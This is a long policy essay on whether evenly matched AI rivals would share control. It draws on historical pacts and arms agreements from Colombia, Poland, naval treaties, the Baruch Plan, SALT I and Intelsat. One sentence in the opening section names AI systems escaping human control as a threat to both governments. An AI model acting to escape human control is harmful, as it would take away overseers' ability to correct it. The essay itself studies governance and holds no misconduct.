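# Would a balance of power among AI rivals lead them to share control?

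## The claim that balanced rivals will share control

A handful of companies and two governments lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each has some reason to fear what the others might do with it. Political rivals in a similar position have sometimes stopped fighting over power and agreed to divide it. One conjecture based on those cases is that AI companies and states will accept some form of shared control if none of them can pull ahead and the contest seriously harms them all. An opposing view, at least as common, is that close competition will make them hurry and cut corners.

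In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, who works on technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, names the American firms Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. He describes the competition among states as bipolar, with the United States and China dominant and the European Union, the Gulf States, India, Japan and South Korea looking for an edge in chips, energy or data centres. The corporate and state contests overlap. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Segal judges that the Communist Party firmly controls China's technology firms. An American company can therefore make promises that its government does not share, but a Chinese company can hardly do so.

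### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the hopeful claim runs like this:

1. No rival is strong enough to impose its will on the others at acceptable cost. Such a state of affairs is a balance, or parity.
2. Continued conflict is costly for every rival, including the eventual winner.
3. External pressure, a threat or cost from outside the rivalry, makes continued conflict worse for all of them.
4. Each rival therefore prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble on having everything.
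5. So they negotiate a pact, an agreement in which power holders accept limits on their power, or give up part of it, in return for guarantees.

The harm from conflict is harder to find in AI than in a civil war. Armies that fight to a standstill lose soldiers and money every month, while AI companies sell products as they compete, and investors fund them to continue. Segal puts private investment in AI in the United States at more than $109 billion for 2024. Any harm to the rivals would come mainly from risks that have not yet materialized, such as accidents with poorly tested systems or a war between states, and the rivals must believe in those risks before they will make concessions to avoid them. External pressure is also hard to find. Governments can pressure companies, but few outsiders can pressure the US and Chinese governments at once. AI systems that escaped human control would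 threaten both governments, but would push them to share control only if both took the threat seriously.

Rivals can also fail to reach a deal that both want, because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### Where the argument comes from

Dankwart Rustow (1970), in *民主转型* (a Chinese edition of the article "Transitions to Democracy"), rejected the idea that countries need prosperity or prior agreement on values to become democratic, and proposed a sequence instead. First, entrenched forces that care deeply about the issues go through a long, inconclusive struggle. Political leaders then deliberately decide to live with their differences and set up rules for doing so. Finally, politicians and voters get used to the rules. In this account, nobody has to want democracy for its own sake, and the compromise is second best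 for everyone involved. Conservatives may concede because they fear a worse position later, radicals may accept the compromise as a first instalment, and both may be exhausted or afraid of civil war.

Rustow's one background condition is national unity, meaning that the great majority of citizens must have no doubt about which political community they belong to. American AI companies meet that condition among themselves, but the United States and China do not. Rustow also set aside countries where the main push for democracy came from abroad, so his article lends little support to the step about external pressure. He gives balance a modest role. Some balance of forces may keep the contestants from expelling or exterminating one another, but he treats compromise as a choice that leaders can refuse.

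Sweden was one of the two countries the model was based on. Rustow (1971), in *Sweden's Transition to Democracy*, found that the impetus for democracy there came from "a prolonged and indecisive conflict" between people without the vote and an oligarchy of officials, industrialists and farmers. Reformers gathered 364,000 signatures for a petition in 1899, and as many as 116,000 workers joined a political strike in 1902. By then leading Conservatives had begun to think universal suffrage inevitable, at least for the lower chamber of parliament, and started looking for what they called "guarantees". One of them, Gustaf Axel Berg, warned his side that if it waited, universal suffrage would come anyway, without the guarantees. The compromise of 1907 gave men the vote for the lower chamber and gave the Conservatives proportional representation, which delayed a solid majority for the left.

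Berg's warning matters for the AI case because the balance in Sweden was unstable. The Conservatives settled because they expected to grow weaker. A rival that expects to grow stronger has good reason to wait, and several AI companies could expect this at the same time, though they cannot all be right. Foreign events also played a part in Sweden, mostly by changing beliefs, but they did not give the two sides a common enemy. Wider suffrage in Norway, Britain, Belgium and Finland made reform look unavoidable, and the collapse of the German empire in 1918 gave the Conservatives a sense of doom that helped the final reforms pass.

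Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter generalised such bargains into the concept of a pact in their 1986 book on transitions from authoritarian rule in southern Europe and Latin America. *The Legacy of Transitions* (Encarnación 2003) draws on them to define pacts as agreements in which a small group of actors sets new rules for the use of power, and each promises to leave alone what matters most to the others. Pacts typically arise when the groups need each other and none can impose its preferred solution alone. O'Donnell and Schmitter did not think every transition needed a pact. Rulers in total disarray may have to leave without guarantees, and rulers who are still strong may dictate the terms. Because both exceptions involve an imbalance of power, this is the clearest support in the older literature for the idea that balance favours a negotiated outcome.

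Some 25 years later, Schmitter revised part of this account in *Reflections on 'Transitology'*. He and O'Donnell had treated democratisation as a domestic affair, but outside pressure mattered much more than they expected, especially where the European Union could offer membership. Schmitter also argued that most pacts start inside the ruling camp. Autocrats can suppress their opponents but cannot prevent factions among themselves, and depending on the balance of forces, one faction either imposes a change or bargains with moderates in the opposition. For AI, that would make a quarrel within a company or government as important as the gap in power between two of them.

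Arend Lijphart's work on countries split by religion, language or ethnicity is the source closest to the claim about AI. Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, lists eleven decisions to establish power-sharing, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994. The arrangements had the same general shape: a government that included all the important groups, as much autonomy as possible for each group, proportional representation, and a minority veto on vital matters. In most cases the leaders acted under great tension and actual or potential violence. Apart from the South Africans, the leaders did not copy an earlier agreement. Lijphart concludes that leaders kept reinventing power-sharing because it was the rational choice when civil strife threatened.

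This pattern is impressive, but the list includes only countries whose leaders reached an agreement. It leaves out divided countries that faced the same danger and fought on, so we can't tell from it how often danger produces a deal. Not all of the deals lasted, either. In *Power Sharing*, Wolff and Cordell write that, of eight classic examples, Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and (so far) Belgium have had long periods of stability, while Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia have not.

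A pact among the strong can also leave everybody else worse off. The political scientist Adam Przeworski warned that pacts may turn into "cartels of incumbents against contenders". Encarnación reports that critics draw this lesson from Venezuela and Colombia, where agreements in the 1950s kept democracy alive but shut many people out. Encarnación thinks the critics generalise too far. In Spain after the dictator Francisco Franco, pacts helped establish democracy, and the explanation offered is that they included a wide range of parties with strong ties to ordinary voters. A pact among three AI companies would have no such ties unless somebody created them.

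### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

People who call balance a "precondition" for sharing control may mean that it is necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful. If balance is necessary, rivals never share control without it, and a single dominant power that voluntarily shared control would refute the claim. If balance is sufficient, balanced rivals always end up sharing control, and one evenly matched pair that kept competing and never shared control would refute the claim. If balance is merely helpful, rivals share control more often with it than without it, which we can test only by comparing many cases.

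The conjecture about AI seems to be that balance, combined with costs and external pressure, is sufficient for rivals to share control. Its sources support a much weaker claim. In Rustow's account, leaders can always refuse to share power. Lijphart's 1977 book on plural societies lists conditions that favour power-sharing, including a balance among the groups and an external threat that all of them see as a common danger, but he considered these conditions helpful, neither necessary nor sufficient. Even that is disputed. *The favourable factors for consociational democracy* (Bogaards 1998) ranks the factors among the most contested parts of Lijphart's theory of this kind of power-sharing, which he called "consociational", with disagreement over both the list and its status. Someone who thinks balance is sufficient might want to help a lagging rival catch up, but if balance is only helpful,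 that policy may add a competitor without producing a pact.

A field can also have several rivals without a balance of power. Suppose five companies build advanced AI and one of them is two years ahead of the other four. The field is multipolar, meaning it has several independent centres of power, but it has no parity if the leader can do as it likes. Whether a multipolar field has parity depends on the capability gap, the difference between the leader and a follower, measured in time (months behind) or in level (how much more the leader can do).

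The question is more complicated between states, because AI is not their only source of strength. Segal's figures for May 2025 give the United States about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China 15 percent. The two may still be balanced, because balance depends on whether one side can impose its will without suffering unacceptable harm, and China has nuclear weapons. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that if one project seemed likely to take over the world, rivals with civilization-destroying weapons might strike first. So a state that trails in AI, unlike a company that does, may still be able to inflict unacceptable harm on a rival, even one that defeats it.

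### Four possible outcomes

"Cooperation" among AI rivals could mean several things, so this section distinguishes four outcomes, ordered by how much control each rival gives up. The order is not a ranking by merit, since a limit that rivals keep to may do more good than a badly run joint project.

| Outcome | What the rivals accept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of control | A binding say for each over the same AI systems or projects, through joint ownership, votes or vetoes | An international laboratory whose members vote on what it builds |
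| Mutual limits | Restrictions on what each does with its own AI projects | A treaty that caps the computing power of any one training run |
| Talks without obligations | Nothing binding | A summit that ends in a declaration of principles |
| Race | Nothing; each goes faster, or takes more risk, than it would if the others held back | A company that skips safety tests because a competitor is about to release a model |

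Sharing control differs from accepting mutual limits in who decides what a particular system does. In a joint project, the rivals decide together, and none of them can use the system over a valid veto. When two governments sign an arms-control treaty that caps their missiles, each still commands the missiles it keeps and has no vote on where the other points its own. Such a treaty needs verification, the means by which the parties check that the others are keeping it, but inspecting a rival's missiles doesn't give a government any say over their use. An international agency for AI could involve either arrangement. It would enforce mutual limits if it checked training runs against a fixed ceiling, whereas its members would share control if they voted on whether each run could go ahead.

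Mutual limits can serve many purposes. One that often comes up in AI is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Competition is a race only when rivals speed up or take risks because of each other. Rivals can talk while they race, but the outcome still counts as a race.

### The opposing claim

One argument holds that evenly matched rivals will race, because they are most tempted to cut corners on safety when the capability gap between them is small. A leader two years ahead can spend three months on safety tests and still lead, but a leader one month ahead cannot. A follower one month behind can see that hurrying a little would put it in front, while a follower many years behind gains almost nothing by hurrying.

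The argument gets stronger the more a small lead is worth. Many people in AI expect, or fear, a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities grow much faster than before. A lead of a few weeks at the start might then grow into a decisive advantage, large enough to dominate all rivals. Segal raises a milder version of this concern for states, that middle powers may never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves. A rival that believes this has reason to race, both to gain the advantage and for fear that another will gain it first. Even a rival that would gladly slow down if the others did may speed up because it cannot see whether they have slowed.

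*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for a world of many AI powers but concedes much of this. It lists dangers including persistent instability, as one actor after another might attempt a takeover, and "multipolar traps", in which self-interest compels each party to act against the interest of all.

The claim that balanced rivals will share control and the claim that they will race both assume self-interested rivals of similar strength, but they differ on how much a small lead can achieve. In Sweden, a month's head start would not have given either the Conservatives or the suffrage movement control of the country, so the standoff could continue until a compromise looked better. If a month's head start in AI can win everything, no rival will accept a standoff. Both claims could hold, one after the other. The compromises Rustow described came at the end of a struggle, so a race today would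 not rule out a pact later, if the race stayed undecided for long enough. He thought a full transition to democracy took at least a generation.

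## Historical cases of bargains between rivals

Rustow's sequence, a long fight and then a deliberate compromise, fits Colombia unusually well. Two parties there fought until a general took power from both, and then they agreed to split the government equally. In Poland, the Communists and their opponents struck a bargain in 1989 that broke down within months. The best-known attempts between states concerned battleships in 1922, the atomic bomb in 1946 and long-range missiles in 1972. Intelsat, a satellite system that the United States and its allies owned together from 1964, comes closest to a joint AI project. These six cases give some support to the claim that a balance of power would lead AI rivals to share control, but rivals of similar strength mostly agreed to limit their weapons or divide government offices, and Intelsat came from the United States when it was far ahead of its partners.

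### Colombia's National Front

Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives had alternated between elections and civil wars since the mid-nineteenth century. In 1946 the Conservatives won the presidency because the Liberals ran two candidates, who together took about 800,000 votes to the winner's 566,000. The Liberals kept both houses of Congress. Violence was already spreading in the countryside when an assassin killed the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in April 1948. It then grew into the undeclared civil war known as La Violencia. The working paper *State conflict and political regime in Colombia* estimates that there were 150,000 to 200,000 political killings, in a country of 11.6 million people.

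The two parties, roughly similar in strength and already frightened by the conflict, tried and failed to share power before the worst of the killing. After Gaitán's death the Conservative president, Mariano Ospina Pérez, gave the Liberals important ministries and proposed that the parties take turns in the presidency. But he also tolerated, and probably supported, the Conservative extremists who were attacking Liberals in the provinces. The Liberals left the government, Ospina closed Congress in 1949, and the hardliner Laureano Gómez won a presidential election that the Liberals boycotted.

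This changed when a third contender emerged. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla overthrew Gómez in 1953 with open Liberal support, then tried to stay in office and build his own following, which threatened both parties. In July 1956 Gómez met the Liberal leader Alberto Lleras Camargo in Spain, and they agreed in the Pact of Benidorm to work towards a series of coalition governments. *El Frente Nacional revisitado* (Duque Daza, 2019) traces the steps that followed. A second pact, in March 1957, committed the parties to oppose the general's re-election. Student protests, the Catholic Church and the threat of a general strike helped push Rojas out in May. In July, with a military junta in charge, the parties settled how they would divide power in the Pact of Sitges, and voters later approved the main terms in a plebiscite.

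Under Colombia's National Front, the Liberals and Conservatives each got half the seats in Congress, the departmental assemblies and the town councils, regardless of the vote. Ministries, Supreme Court seats and most political appointments were split the same way. Bills needed a two-thirds majority, so neither party could legislate alone. A constitutional amendment of 1959 made the parties alternate in the presidency until 1974. The parties shared control of a single state, and the arrangement favoured the weaker side. In the 1958 election the Liberals won 58 percent of the vote, but each party took 40 of the 80 Senate seats.

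Colombia's National Front worked as a peace agreement. By 1963 or 1964 the killing between Liberals and Conservatives had almost stopped, and four presidents took office on schedule while much of Latin America was under dictators. But nobody outside the two parties could hold office except under one of their labels. Gustavo Rojas Pinilla ran that way in 1970 and lost the presidency by fewer than 64,000 votes. Many Colombians suspected fraud, and their grievance led to a new guerrilla movement, the M-19. The rule requiring two-thirds majorities in Congress also gave quite small factions a veto, which the allies of big landowners used to weaken or block land reform. Because the parties could not compete with each other, politicians competed within them, and Duque Daza lists the resulting splits among the effects that the founders neither foresaw nor wanted. Open competition for Congress returned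 in 1974, though the last power-sharing rules survived until 1986.

La Violencia also provides some evidence against the idea that a balance of power makes peace more likely. In *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?*, Chacón, Robinson and Torvik (2011) argue that a party strong enough to win an election is probably strong enough to win a fight as well. Evenly matched parties may therefore both find fighting attractive, while a small minority won't start a war it expects to lose. They tested part of this argument on 755 Colombian municipalities, using the 1946 vote to measure each party's support and historians' records to locate partisan killings between 1946 and 1950. About a quarter of the municipalities had such killings, which were more common where the vote had been close. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness was associated with a rise of more than six percentage points in the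 chance of violence.

The link held up when they controlled for geography, literacy, land conflicts and regional differences, though they warn that it may not be causal. In their model, both parties prefer elections when fighting is damaging enough, however evenly the voters divide. That fits the timing of the pact better than parity does, because the parties had been close in strength throughout, while the high death toll and the general's rule were new.

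### Poland's Round Table

In Poland, each side had a different kind of strength. The Communist government had the army and the police. The trade union Solidarity, which the government had banned after imposing martial law in 1981, had a following that had survived repression and whose size nobody could measure. Strikes broke out again in 1988, the economy was in crisis, and the Church pressed for negotiations. Western governments backed Solidarity. Above all, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms made it doubtful that the Soviet Union would send troops to save the Polish Communists, so the change in outside pressure weakened the government much more than Solidarity.

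Talks ran from 6 February to 5 April 1989. The government agreed to legalize Solidarity and to let voters choose all 100 members of a new Senate. In return, the Communists and their allied parties were guaranteed 299 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the more powerful lower house, with the other 161 open to competition. The reserved seats fell just short of the two-thirds needed to overrule the Senate. Both sides expected the two houses together to choose the Communist leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, as president. On paper, the two sides would share control, with the Communists holding more of it.

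The June election proved the assumption behind the bargain wrong. Solidarity won all 161 open seats in the Sejm and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. The government had also put 35 leading figures on a national list, where they ran unopposed and lost only if at least half the voters crossed out their names. Thirty-three of them lost, including the prime minister.

Solidarity kept to the deal. It let the government change the electoral rules between the two rounds so that the ruling camp could still fill the 33 empty seats. In July a few of its members spoiled their ballots to help Jaruzelski become president, and he won with 270 votes, one more than he needed. The deal's weak point was that the Communist Party itself held only 173 of the 299 reserved seats. Two smaller parties that had followed it for four decades held 76 and 27. Once those two changed sides, Solidarity could count on 264 votes,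 more than the 231 it needed. On 24 August, 81 days after the first round, Jaruzelski nominated Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity as prime minister. The Communists kept the interior and defence ministries for a time. In December 1990 Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, replaced Jaruzelski as president.

Colombia's guarantees also protected the weaker party, and they lasted 16 years. They probably outlasted Poland's because the weaker party in Colombia could retaliate if the stronger one broke the agreement. The Colombian Conservatives still had a million and a half voters and a recent record of fighting. The Polish Communists had relied on fear of their own police and of Soviet tanks, and by the summer of 1989 few people were afraid of either. Both sides in Poland had also negotiated without knowing how strong they were. Rival AI developers, who keep their best models to themselves, could easily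 make the same mistake, and a single public demonstration of a model might then undo their pact, as the June vote undid the Polish one.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval powers of 1921 had recently won a war together and were about to try to outbuild one another. The United States had ordered enough battleships to give it the strongest fleet in the world. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. Britain wanted to keep first place but was deep in debt and could hardly afford to. Taxpayers and legislators who saw no reason to pay for another arms race pushed the three countries together, even though they had no common enemy.

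When the conference opened in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, whether finished or still under construction) if Britain and Japan scrapped 36 between them. The treaty of February 1922 then fixed the total tonnage of capital ships that each signatory could keep:

| Signatory | Tons | Relative to the United States |
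|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

It also capped a single battleship at 35,000 tons and halted most new construction for ten years.

Japan's delegates had asked for 70 percent. American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60, so Hughes held out for 60. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised to build no new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. A large American fleet without nearby bases could not easily fight in Japanese waters, so the unequal tonnages left something close to a balance where Japan most wanted one.

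The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set mutual limits on warships. It set up no inspections, and hardly needed any for battleships, which take years to build and are very hard to hide. Competition moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could have, and the powers began building cruisers up to the permitted size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on cruiser totals only in 1930, in London.

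By then, many Japanese officers considered the 60 percent ratio both an insult and a danger, and their influence on policy grew in the early 1930s. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and in December 1934 gave the two years' notice required to leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. A fixed ratio suits rivals only while they all accept the ranking it implies, and Japan's leaders no longer did.

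### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to put the whole field of atomic energy under international ownership. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. It drew on a report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group had concluded that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on atomic bombs, because the same mines and plants could supply both reactors and bombs. They wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous step, starting with uranium mining. Baruch added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

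If governments had accepted the American plan, they would have shared control over the most powerful technology of its time. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over who should move first. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the new authority was running, which would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own research while the American stockpile still existed. Five days after the American proposal, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the bomb, destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. Soviet leaders also knew that most members of the authority would be friendly to the United States, and the veto was Moscow's main protection inside the United Nations. On 30 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union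 and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Historians still disagree about whether either government would have gone through with such a scheme. Both faced a commitment problem, and the Soviet Union had another reason to refuse. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. A country that expects to have its own weapon within a few years has little to gain from permanent rules that its rival drafts before then.

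Imbalance may partly explain why the two governments failed to agree, but the American monopoly gave the United States only a limited advantage. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946, and the Soviet army stood in the centre of Europe, so Washington could not have imposed its will without unacceptable losses. By the broad definition of balance, the two may already have been balanced. Later events also fit poorly with the claim that balance leads rivals to share control. The Soviet test in 1949 ended the monopoly, yet neither government made a serious attempt to revive the idea of joint ownership. They raced for two decades before they agreed to any limits on their long-range missiles.

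### SALT I

The two countries agreed to those limits when their missile forces were close to equal. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, at about the time the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in land-based missiles. By then, each could destroy the other even after a first strike. The arms race was also expensive for both. The Soviet Union was also worried about China. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed along their border in 1969, and China's leaders received President Richard Nixon in Beijing in February 1972. Three months later, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow.

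The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. The reasoning was that if either side built a large shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it. The second document, a five-year interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers. It left the Soviet Union with more of them, with about 1,600 on land to the Americans' 1,054 and up to 950 allowed on submarines to the Americans' 710. American negotiators could accept this because the United States was ahead in other areas, above all bombers and the number of warheads.

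The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not restrict missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The United States had begun to deploy such missiles in 1970, when the Soviet Union had not yet tested any. During the talks, each government proposed a ban on terms that the other was sure to refuse. The Americans insisted on inspections inside Soviet territory, while the Soviets wanted to keep testing unrestricted so that they could catch up. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was putting multiple warheads on its own missiles, many of which were larger than the American ones and could carry more. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with such missiles would be like. By the early 1980s each country had thousands more long-range warheads than when they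 signed the agreement.

The difficulty of verification also shaped these gaps. The two governments could use satellites to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile. So they limited weapons that they could count and in which neither had much of an advantage. A similar agreement on AI might cap the number of chips but leave out the algorithms that determine how much a developer can do with them.

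Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted mutual limits while continuing their arms race. The freeze on missile launchers formally expired in 1977, but both governments kept observing it while they negotiated a successor. The treaty on missile defence lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Intelsat

The partners in Intelsat were never close to equal. By the early 1960s the United States had a long lead in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. The research group Forethought, which proposes Intelsat as a template for an international AI project, reports in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Washington committed itself to a multinational system in 1962 without consulting its allies. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system,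 saw that their technology was not good enough, and decided to get the best terms they could.

The American government had several reasons to want partners. It was losing the space race to the Soviet Union and hoped for a quick success that would impress developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve those countries. And although the United States was dominant in technology, it needed foreign consent. A satellite link is useless without a ground station at the other end, and an international body, in which every country had one vote, allocated the radio frequencies.

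An August 1964 treaty set up a global communications satellite system whose members jointly owned the satellites and held votes in proportion to what they paid (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, held 61.0 percent for the United States and also managed the system. Britain held 8.4 percent, France and West Germany 6.1 percent each, Canada 3.75 percent, Australia 2.75 percent, Japan 2.0 percent and the Vatican 0.05 percent.

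Members that joined later could hold no more than 17 percent in total, and each founder's share shrank in proportion to make room for them. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent, which was enough to win any ordinary vote and block any proposal. On 14 kinds of important decision, such as the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, Comsat, the American member, also needed the support of partners holding at least 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent, so Comsat had to win over at least one European member.

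On some of the most urgent questions, however, the requirement dropped from 12.5 to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply the votes together, while Britain alone would have been a tenth of a percentage point short. The Europeans could therefore delay the United States on these questions but not block it permanently. According to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously anyway.

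Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts for free when building further satellites, but the treaty excluded anything to do with launchers. The rockets that lift satellites can also carry nuclear warheads. The Americans shared control of a commercial system but kept this more dangerous technology to themselves.

The main concession Europe won was a promise that the terms were temporary. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies accepted a poor deal in return for a new negotiation that would start by 1969. The United States tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, regardless of the US share of traffic, and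 took management away from Comsat after a transition that ended in 1979. It also allowed separate regional systems.

Intelsat reached worldwide coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and dominated international satellite traffic for more than a decade. Regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables then took some of its business, and the United States lost much of its interest in Intelsat when the Cold War ended. Its members privatized it in 2001. ITSO (2026), the small treaty organization that remained to oversee the company's public obligations, records its later sale to a competitor, SES.

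The United States really did share control of Intelsat, since it could not choose a satellite design without the agreement of some of its allies. But the members were already allies. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, which remained small. Intelsat shows that a leader will sometimes share a strategic technology with its friends to compete better with its enemy. A joint AI project between the United States and Europe would be similar, while one between the United States and China would be more like the Baruch Plan.

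### How far the pattern holds

| Case | Relative strength | Outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States and Britain equal, Japan at 60 percent | Mutual limits | Nearly 15 years |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American nuclear monopoly | Talks, then a race | None |
| National Front, 1957 | Two large parties, the Liberals somewhat ahead | Sharing of control | 16 years, as planned |
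| Intelsat, 1964 | United States far ahead | Sharing of control, with an American majority | 8 years on the first terms, 37 in all |
| SALT I, 1972 | Near parity | Mutual limits alongside a race | 5 years for launchers, 30 for defences |
| Round Table, 1989 | Unknown until the vote, then lopsided | Sharing of control | About 5 months before the opposition led the government |

In four of the six cases, the rivals were close in strength or believed they might be, and they reached an agreement in all four. The only outright failure came when one side had a monopoly. So far, this favours the claim that a balance of power would lead AI rivals to share control.

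However, what the rivals agreed on seems to have depended less on the balance of power than on what they were dividing. A country has one presidency and one army, so the Colombian and Polish rivals had to share them, surrender them or fight over them. Governments can each have their own fleets and missiles, and rivals agreed to limit these. AI is more like missiles in this respect, because each company or state can run its own systems. If that reading is right, evenly matched AI rivals might well agree to mutual limits, but they would need another reason to share control. Intelsat's founders had one, because a telephone network becomes more useful with every country that joins.

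Dominance by one side does not lead to sharing any more reliably than a balance of power does. The United States was far ahead when it proposed joint ownership of nuclear technology in 1946 and of communications satellites in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union rejected the first proposal, and the Europeans accepted the second. The Soviet Union could build a bomb on its own, but the Europeans could not build their own satellite system. The Europeans were also allies, and communications satellites were less threatening than nuclear weapons. Any of these differences could explain the result, and two cases are too few to separate them.

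Comparisons within a single case are a little more informative, since the rivals stay the same. Colombia's parties failed to share power in 1948 and 1949 but succeeded in 1957, though the balance between them had not shifted much. By then the conflict had done more harm, and a general threatened both parties. In this case, the argument's step about external pressure explains the outcome better than its step about balance. But a pact against a third contender can easily become the kind of cartel that Przeworski warned about, as it did in Colombia.

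Rivals also tended to shift their competition to whatever an agreement left open. The naval powers competed in cruisers after 1922, the United States and the Soviet Union in multiple warheads after 1972, and factions fought inside the Colombian parties. The agreements did stop the naval powers from building battleships for years, and they stopped Liberals and Conservatives from killing each other. But anyone who looked only at what the rivals had agreed to limit would have overestimated how much the rivalry had eased.

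Like Lijphart's list, this one can't show how likely rivals are to make a deal, because most of the rivals on it signed an agreement or came close. The United States was a party to four of the six cases, so they are hardly independent. Judging the balance of power in hindsight is also risky, since a careful observer could have called Poland a stalemate before June 1989, but nobody would have by July.

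A different choice of cases could easily break the pattern. In 1912 Germany was a near-equal of Britain, with a battle fleet more than half the size of Britain's, and both countries were struggling with the expense. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement, but the talks failed and the naval race continued. In 1962 Britain and France, which were also closely matched, signed a treaty to build the supersonic airliner Concorde together. They agreed to split the work and the cost equally, with neither country as the dominant partner.

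## Comparisons across transitions, civil wars and arms agreements

Several political scientists have compared many cases of one kind instead of relying on a few hand-picked ones, and some of their studies include rivals who never reached an agreement. The results mostly count against the idea that an even balance of power makes rivals share control. They give more support to the idea that rivals need outside guarantees and a safe way to check on each other.

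Large samples can mislead too, because rivals choose whether to sign a pact. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of rivals, 50 are tired of fighting and will keep the peace whatever happens, while the other 50 will fight. If 40 of the tired pairs sign pacts and nobody else does, all 40 pacts hold, but only 10 of the 60 pairs without a pact stay at peace. The pacts look effective although they did nothing. Selection can also make useful pacts look ineffective, if mediators go to the worst conflicts.

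Relative strength is also hard to measure. If a historian calls two sides evenly matched because they compromised, then balance explains every compromise by definition. A fair test needs evidence of strength other than the compromise itself, preferably from before anyone knew the outcome.

### Transitions from communism

The idea that stalemate produces compromise came largely from cases in southern Europe and Latin America. McFaul (2002), in *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, tested it on the 28 countries that abandoned communism around 1990. He measured each side's strength by the legislative election closest to the transition, usually the first with several parties. If the Communists or their opponents won more than 60 percent, he classed them as the stronger side, and otherwise he classed the balance as even. He then compared the balance of power with how free each country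 was in 2000, according to the American organisation Freedom House. His table leaves out Bulgaria and Yugoslavia, which are hard to place.

| Stronger side at the transition | Democracies | Partial democracies | Dictatorships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the old regime | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Old regime | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The evenly balanced countries mostly ended up with unstable regimes between democracy and dictatorship. In Tajikistan, a civil war between balanced forces killed 50,000 people within a year of independence. In the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev and the leaders of nine republics came close in the summer of 1991 to an accord that would have divided powers between them. Hardliners attempted a coup before it took effect. When the coup failed, Boris Yeltsin, the leader of the Russian republic, felt strong enough to ignore the accord. Another standoff in Moscow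 in 1993 ended in violence, and Yeltsin dictated the rules that followed. The country that came closest to a pact was Moldova, where moderates on both sides cooperated but never signed one.

McFaul argues that an even balance leaves both sides unsure who would win. That uncertainty might lead them to compromise, as the older literature assumed, but it might also lead each side to believe it can win. In *The Missing Variable* (2006), McFaul adds that earlier scholars missed the second possibility because they studied only the stalemates that ended in democracy. Angola's stalemate lasted decades without producing a democratic pact.

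Where one side was clearly stronger, its beliefs decided the outcome. Democrats who could have shut out their old rulers set up fair elections instead, and former Communists won them in Poland in 1993 and in Hungary in 1994. These cases are evidence against the claim that rivals never give up power without a balance of power. But they offer little reassurance to anyone who must trust the stronger side in advance, since the old rulers of Central Asia had the same freedom and used it to build new dictatorships.

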